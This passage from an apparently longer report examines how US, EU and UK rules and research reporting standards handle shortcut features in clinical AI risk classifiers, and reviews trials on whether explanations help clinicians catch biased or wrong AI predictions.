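A closer comparison is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in 2024. It estimates the risk of sepsis from measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. Its developers published results from outside hospitals, with an AUROC of about 0.81. Reviewers could consider each of its inputs in turn because the list is fixed, but they couldn't do the same for every word that might appear in a clinical note.

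### The end of the source attributes rule

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these attributes as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how its developer validated it and will maintain it.

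These attributes, often called a model card, didn't show which features had produced a score. But a hospital could learn from them that a tool had been trained on data from a single medical center, or that nobody had tested it elsewhere. They also applied to predictive tools that the FDA did not review.

ONC proposed dropping the model card requirement in December 2025. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Hospitals can't easily get the information in the model card any other way, so low use would be a fair reason to redesign the card rather than drop it.

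*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule, released on October 26, 2026, eliminates the model cards. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the start date at 60 days after publication, which was due on October 28, with a few provisions starting on January 1, 2027. The requirement is therefore about to end, but hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Large hospital systems are more likely to get it than small ones.

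### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if its purpose is the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease in individual patients. A classifier that predicts a patient's death would normally qualify. Unlike American law, the regulation has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, a notified body (an independent organization designated by a government) checks the manufacturer's evidence.

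Under EU guidance from 2020, a manufacturer's clinical evaluation of its software has to show a valid clinical association between the software's output and the patient's condition, accurate processing of the input, and useful results in the intended patients. The first requirement concerns the output, so it doesn't ensure that the model uses medically valid features. A risk score can have a real association with death even when part of that association comes from the ward's name. The guidance also refers to the inputs that the manufacturer has selected, so a strict assessor could still ask why the model receives ward names.

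The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. Several of them bear on shortcuts:

- **Data.** Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.
- **Documentation.** The technical file must explain the system's general logic, the main design choices and the relevance of its different parameters.
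- **Transparency.** Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any functions that help explain it.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to override the system and must understand the danger of relying on it too much.

The data duty helps most against a site shortcut, because a developer who compares death rates by hospital and ward will see the problem before training a model. The duty to document parameters comes closest to requiring developers to identify which features matter, but a general description could satisfy it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, under a separate list of uses that includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

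None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. A month later, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply to them directly. For now, a European developer has to satisfy the device regulation, which is mainly about performance.

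### The United Kingdom and international principles

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI and other medical software under the same 2002 regulations, which derive from older EU law. Manufacturers need clinical evidence that a product is safe and does what they claim, but no general rule requires them to identify the features behind a prediction. Much stand-alone software is in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to check whether the model relies on medically invalid features before the product goes on sale.

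The MHRA has been planning stricter classes for software and runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators try ways of testing new products. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Voluntary principles that the MHRA published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2024 encourage developers to explain a model's logic where they can.

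The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2025. They call for test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data in both patient and site. They also call for tests under clinically relevant conditions, clear information for users, and monitoring after launch.

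These principles would rule out testing a model only on notes from the wards that supplied its training data. They give much less guidance on how to test for a cue that several hospitals share. Like the national rules, they put more weight on good performance on independent data than on proof of which features the model uses.

### What the reporting standards ask

Researchers also have voluntary standards, some of which address features more directly than regulators do. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers what a paper on a prediction model should report. Authors should explain how they chose the initial predictors and define each one, including how and when it was measured. They should also describe any differences in setting, patients, predictors and outcome between the model's development and test data.

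A study can follow the checklist perfectly and still be weak. For example, researchers who tested their model at only one hospital comply by reporting that they did. It is also unclear what counts as a predictor when a model reads free text. Researchers could list "the discharge summary", but readers wouldn't learn from this that the summary includes the ward's name and a late entry about hospice care.

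TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts the TRIPOD checklist to large language models. Its items include the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and testing. These dates help readers judge whether the test notes might have been in a model's training data. They don't show whether each entry existed when the model made its prediction; checking that would require the time the entry was stored.

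PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study's methods are sound. Its questions cover whether all the predictors would be available when someone uses the model, whether knowledge of the outcome could have influenced them, and whether the outcome's definition includes any of them. The 37 MIMIC studies that Ramadan and colleagues criticized for using diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay would fail the question about availability. The tool addresses this timing problem more plainly than any regulator's document discussed here, but a developer can sell a product without answering its questions.

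### A mortality alert on both routes

Suppose a company trains a language model on notes from two hospitals, Mercy and a quieter one nearby. Every morning, the model reads each inpatient's notes and pages a doctor if it estimates the patient's risk of death within 48 hours at above 10%. It has learned three shortcuts: the ward name "Ward 7 West", the heading "GOALS OF CARE: discussed", and addenda about hospice care that staff saved after the prediction time.

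In the United States, the alert would count as a medical device. The FDA's guidance gives a similar example, an alarm for sepsis or stroke, which fails the third and fourth criteria for excluding decision-support software from device regulation. The company therefore submits results from past patients at its two training hospitals, where the AUROC is 0.90, and at a third hospital, where it is 0.84.

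The ward's name probably explains part of the drop, because the third hospital has no Ward 7 West. But the company could attribute the whole drop to differences between patients, and a reviewer might reasonably consider 0.84 good enough. The late addenda cause no drop if the third hospital's records also include entries from after the prediction time. If that hospital's software prints "GOALS OF CARE" in every note, the model overestimates everyone's risk. A calibration check would reveal this error, but the AUROC would not.

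The company might also sell a version that estimates 90-day risk to help plan care after discharge and shows the doctor which words mattered. If the FDA accepted that this version met the criteria, or chose not to enforce the rules, the doctor would be the main safeguard. She would probably object to "Ward 7 West" if she saw it on the list. She would be less likely to object to "GOALS OF CARE", which looks like a good clinical reason. She couldn't notice the late addenda, because they wouldn't have been written yet when she read the score. Without them, the model would perform worse than the company had promised.

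In the EU, both versions would count as medical devices. The company would probably argue that the alert belongs in class IIb because it prompts a doctor to examine the patient and doesn't decide on treatment. A notified body would then review a clinical evaluation that could rest largely on the same past records and miss the same problems. If the notified body insisted on class III, the company would normally have to run a clinical investigation. A study that scored patients during their care would expose the timing error.

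European manufacturers must also keep collecting evidence after a product goes on sale. This evidence would eventually show that the alert performs worse than expected, but only after patients had been exposed to the error.

The table shows how likely each check is to reveal the shortcuts.

| Check | Ward name | Late hospice addenda | "GOALS OF CARE" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no FDA review: doctor reads the displayed basis | Caught if displayed | Missed | Probably missed |
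| US or EU review: past records from a third hospital | AUROC falls, cause unclear | Missed if those records have late entries | Caught only by checking calibration |
| EU, class III: study of current patients at a new hospital | AUROC falls, cause unclear | Performance falls | Caught only by checking calibration |
| EU AI Act, if its data duties apply | Probably caught | Caught if someone checks storage times | Missed unless someone compares templates |

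The company could fill most of these gaps with records it already has. It could remove entries by storage time, report AUROC and calibration for each hospital, and swap the ward names and headings to see whether the scores change. A reviewer at the FDA or a notified body could ask for the same analyses as performance evidence. Whether anyone does them currently depends on the company and the assigned reviewer.

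## What clinicians accept, and whether explanations help them catch errors

When the FDA doesn't review a classifier, the doctor who reads its output is the main safeguard. She has to notice that something is wrong with the explanation and disregard the prediction. Clinicians often say they want explanations, but once they use a tool, their trust seems to come mostly from experience with it. Trials give little evidence that explanations help them notice a bad prediction.

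### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at SickKids in Toronto. They asked each to imagine an unexpected warning, such as an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who hadn't seemed at risk.

All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant features a prediction was based on, partly so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. If a prediction differed from their own judgment, they would compare the model's features with their own reasons. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was. They didn't expect perfect accuracy, and would accept a weaker model if they understood its limitations.

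The participants were ten people at one children's hospital who already knew about such tools and were discussing hypothetical ones. But *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* found much the same in interviews at a health system that was planning a sepsis alert. Staff wanted to know how the model was developed and which factors it used.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Validation came first among the things that would help them adopt an AI tool, with 88% rating it important that a trusted entity had validated the tool's safety and efficacy and would keep monitoring it. By comparison, 48% rated a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty as important, and 44% rated use by other physicians they knew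 as important. In a smaller group who chose up to two kinds of evidence, half picked peer-reviewed literature and 40% picked American clinical trials.

The survey can't show whether physicians value validation more than explanations. It tested 21 attributes, but the published results name only seven, and explaining the output isn't among them. The survey also covers AI in general. Physicians used AI most often to summarize research (39%), and only 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

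In *AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools*, the American Medical Association announced in June 2025 that clinical AI should give explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. It wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to judge whether a tool is explainable, instead of relying on the developer's claims. Under the policy, an explanation is no substitute for other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials.

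### What leads clinicians to rely on a tool

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses about TREWS, a sepsis warning system they were already using. It had been running for at least six months at their 285-bed community hospital. Its alert page listed the measurements the model used and starred the most important ones.

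The clinicians had little time to explore such features. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly assumed it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had. They didn't think understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions.

Clinicians who used TREWS came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients. Many had also started using it because a colleague or department head endorsed it, or because they had read about its validation. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the validation group "looks like the patients that I'm treating". Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey, however, gave the influence of colleagues low ratings. People may underestimate how much their colleagues' opinions affect them.

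The study covers one well-liked system at one hospital, and two of the researchers had developed the risk score behind it. Still, it describes what clinicians did with a real tool. Its main finding fits Tonekaboni and colleagues' interviews, in which participants also expected to keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

Clinicians can reasonably base their trust in a tool on experience with it, but that experience is a poor way to detect a shortcut. In a later evaluation of TREWS at five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. A doctor who receives 20 alerts would expect seven or eight to be right. If a new note template lowered the rate to 25%, she would expect five, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

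Doctors can't detect some shortcuts from the patients they see. If a model raises the risk score of everyone on Ward 7 West, a doctor who sees only that ward's patients can't compare their scores with those of similar patients elsewhere. The model may still rank her patients sensibly by creatinine, and her trust in it will grow.

### The Jabbour trial

In a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part in the online study.

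Each participant read nine short cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every case, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

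AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, reports that the model was deliberately biased in three of the AI cases. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see an explanation, which was a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. For the age-biased model, the map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

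Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2), which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Each case involved three judgments, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one more wrong judgment for every three patients. Most of the loss was in specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have.

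The explanations in this trial were more helpful than a hospital can usually expect. They correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the input, and Jabbour said her team had considered the errors obvious and expected participants to notice them. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still fail because the reader doesn't act on it.

The trial was limited because it was an online survey without real patients, and its participants were younger than average. A heat map also shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not which feature it used there, and a doctor may not realize that a patch of bone indicates a patient's age. A doctor would know that a ward's name is not a symptom, so written explanations could work better for a classifier that reads notes.

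### Trials with written advice

Researchers have since tested written explanations, though mostly of diagnoses from general language models rather than risk scores. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed 20 real cases. One group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

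*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without a written explanation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how 46 physicians changed their answers after seeing a language model's answers, and whether a supporting citation made a difference.

The table shows how often participants accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice. The studies used different measures, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

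| Study | Form of advice | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Five diagnoses with reasons | 75–88% | 20–37% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 70% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No explanation | 70% | 40% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanation | 75% | 38% |
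| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

In a trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify the model's errors.

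The table doesn't support that conclusion very well, because radiologists resisted wrong diagnoses about as often with little or no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. The benefit of reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step group had just four wrong diagnoses, too few to show much about whether explanations help radiologists catch errors.

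The citation result also matters for attempts to ground predictions in a knowledge base. Physicians were much more likely to accept advice with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers sorted answers by their citations afterwards, so the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, the fall from 92% to 35% is large and suggests that a genuine reference can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

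Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used real admission records, which are closer to the notes a classifier reads. Each of 28 physicians in Chengdu diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading its reasoning. The suggestions helped less experienced physicians but made no significant difference for specialists. When the list omitted the correct disease, physicians often did no better than they had alone, and sometimes did worse, even after reading the reasoning.

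Doctors can agree with a wrong suggestion without having been influenced by it, because a misleading case may lead both the doctor and the model to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by generating suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of those where they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 13 physicians the study could have missed a real effect. The 38.8% agreement among physicians who saw no suggestion still shows that a raw agreement rate can greatly exaggerate over-reliance.

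Researchers can rule out coincidence by planting the errors themselves, as Jabbour's team did. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another such study, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. In that study, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

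Results from routine care may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in a real-world trial were copying a chatbot's assessments. A program could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. That is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what those physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

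### Better formats and training

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that these trials tested poor formats on unprepared readers. Format clearly matters. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists were far more likely to follow wrong advice when they saw five diagnoses, perhaps because a long list seems complete. A hospital that avoided such lists would prevent some errors.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups the proposed remedies into two kinds. Some give users a better idea of how reliable the system is, for example by displaying its certainty. Others encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the model's. The physicians in Yu and colleagues' study did give their own diagnosis first, but wrong suggestions still misled some of them.

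Instead of listing influential words, a note classifier could show the doctor, for example, that a patient's predicted risk is 30% but would be 12% without the ward's name. She would then see the size of the problem as well as its source. None of the trials above tested a display like that.

Training alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect clinicians from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

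### Reviewers at the bedside and before deployment

The most convincing reply is that busy clinicians shouldn't be the ones looking for a model's shortcuts. Jabbour herself wants researchers to identify biased models through careful validation before hospitals use them. A specialist auditor would have very different resources from a doctor responding to an alert.

| | Clinician at the bedside | Auditor before deployment |
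|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds or minutes for each prediction | Days or weeks for each model |
| Information | The patient, including facts nobody has written down, but one prediction at a time | Thousands of past notes with outcomes, results by hospital, and edited notes, but no patient to examine |
| Authority | Can disregard one prediction | Can recommend rejecting, delaying or retraining the model |

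The most important difference between doctors and auditors is probably how much information they have. Suppose a shortcut makes one prediction in 50 wrong. A doctor who reads 100 predictions a month sees two of these errors, mixed in with ordinary mistakes. An auditor with 5,000 notes has 100 such errors and can look for what they have in common. The auditor can also remove the ward's name from all 5,000 notes and measure how the scores change, which no doctor could do during a shift.

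Auditors also have weaknesses. They work with old notes, so they can't catch a shortcut that appears when the hospital later changes its templates. A vendor may refuse them access to the model. Under American Medical Association policy, concerns about intellectual property shouldn't outweigh the need for explainability, but a hospital would need that principle in its contract. Auditors have only the authority the hospital gives them, and small hospitals may not have an auditor.

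Auditors may make the same errors as bedside clinicians, though none of these trials compared the two groups. Even an auditor with clinical training might accept "GOALS OF CARE: discussed" as a sound reason. A hospital could test its own auditors as Jabbour's team tested clinicians, by giving them some models with planted shortcuts and counting how many of the shortcuts they find.

Clinicians at the bedside are still needed to catch errors that concern a single patient. One emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see", such as how ill somebody looks. Clinicians can also help auditors once a model is in use. TREWS had a button for questions and feedback, and physicians in the American Medical Association's survey rated a designated feedback channel among their top requirements. If doctors on one ward reject far more alerts than doctors elsewhere,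 an auditor has reason to check whether the model is using the ward's name.

### What acceptance shows about a model's features

Clinicians' acceptance matters because a tool that nobody uses can't help patients. Acceptance is good evidence that a tool fits clinicians' work, but much weaker evidence that the model relies on medically valid features.

Clinicians are well qualified to judge whether a feature is relevant, provided the explanation is faithful and they have time to read it. But they can't tell from a list of features whether each one was available at the time of prediction, or from experience at one hospital whether it is stable.

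Clinicians may even accept a model more readily when it tells them nothing new. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed wanted predictions that matched their expectations and the patient's condition. A model that mostly repeats doctors' own decisions, such as palliative-care referrals, will often match their expectations, so they may come to trust it more than a model that identifies patients they have overlooked.

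For the same reason, a clinician's rejection of a prediction doesn't show that the model's features are invalid. Henry and colleagues warn that clinicians may reject predictions that come too early to verify. After clinicians gave feedback, the TREWS team delayed its alerts until a patient had signs of organ dysfunction that staff could confirm. When the clinicians were asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, they suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.
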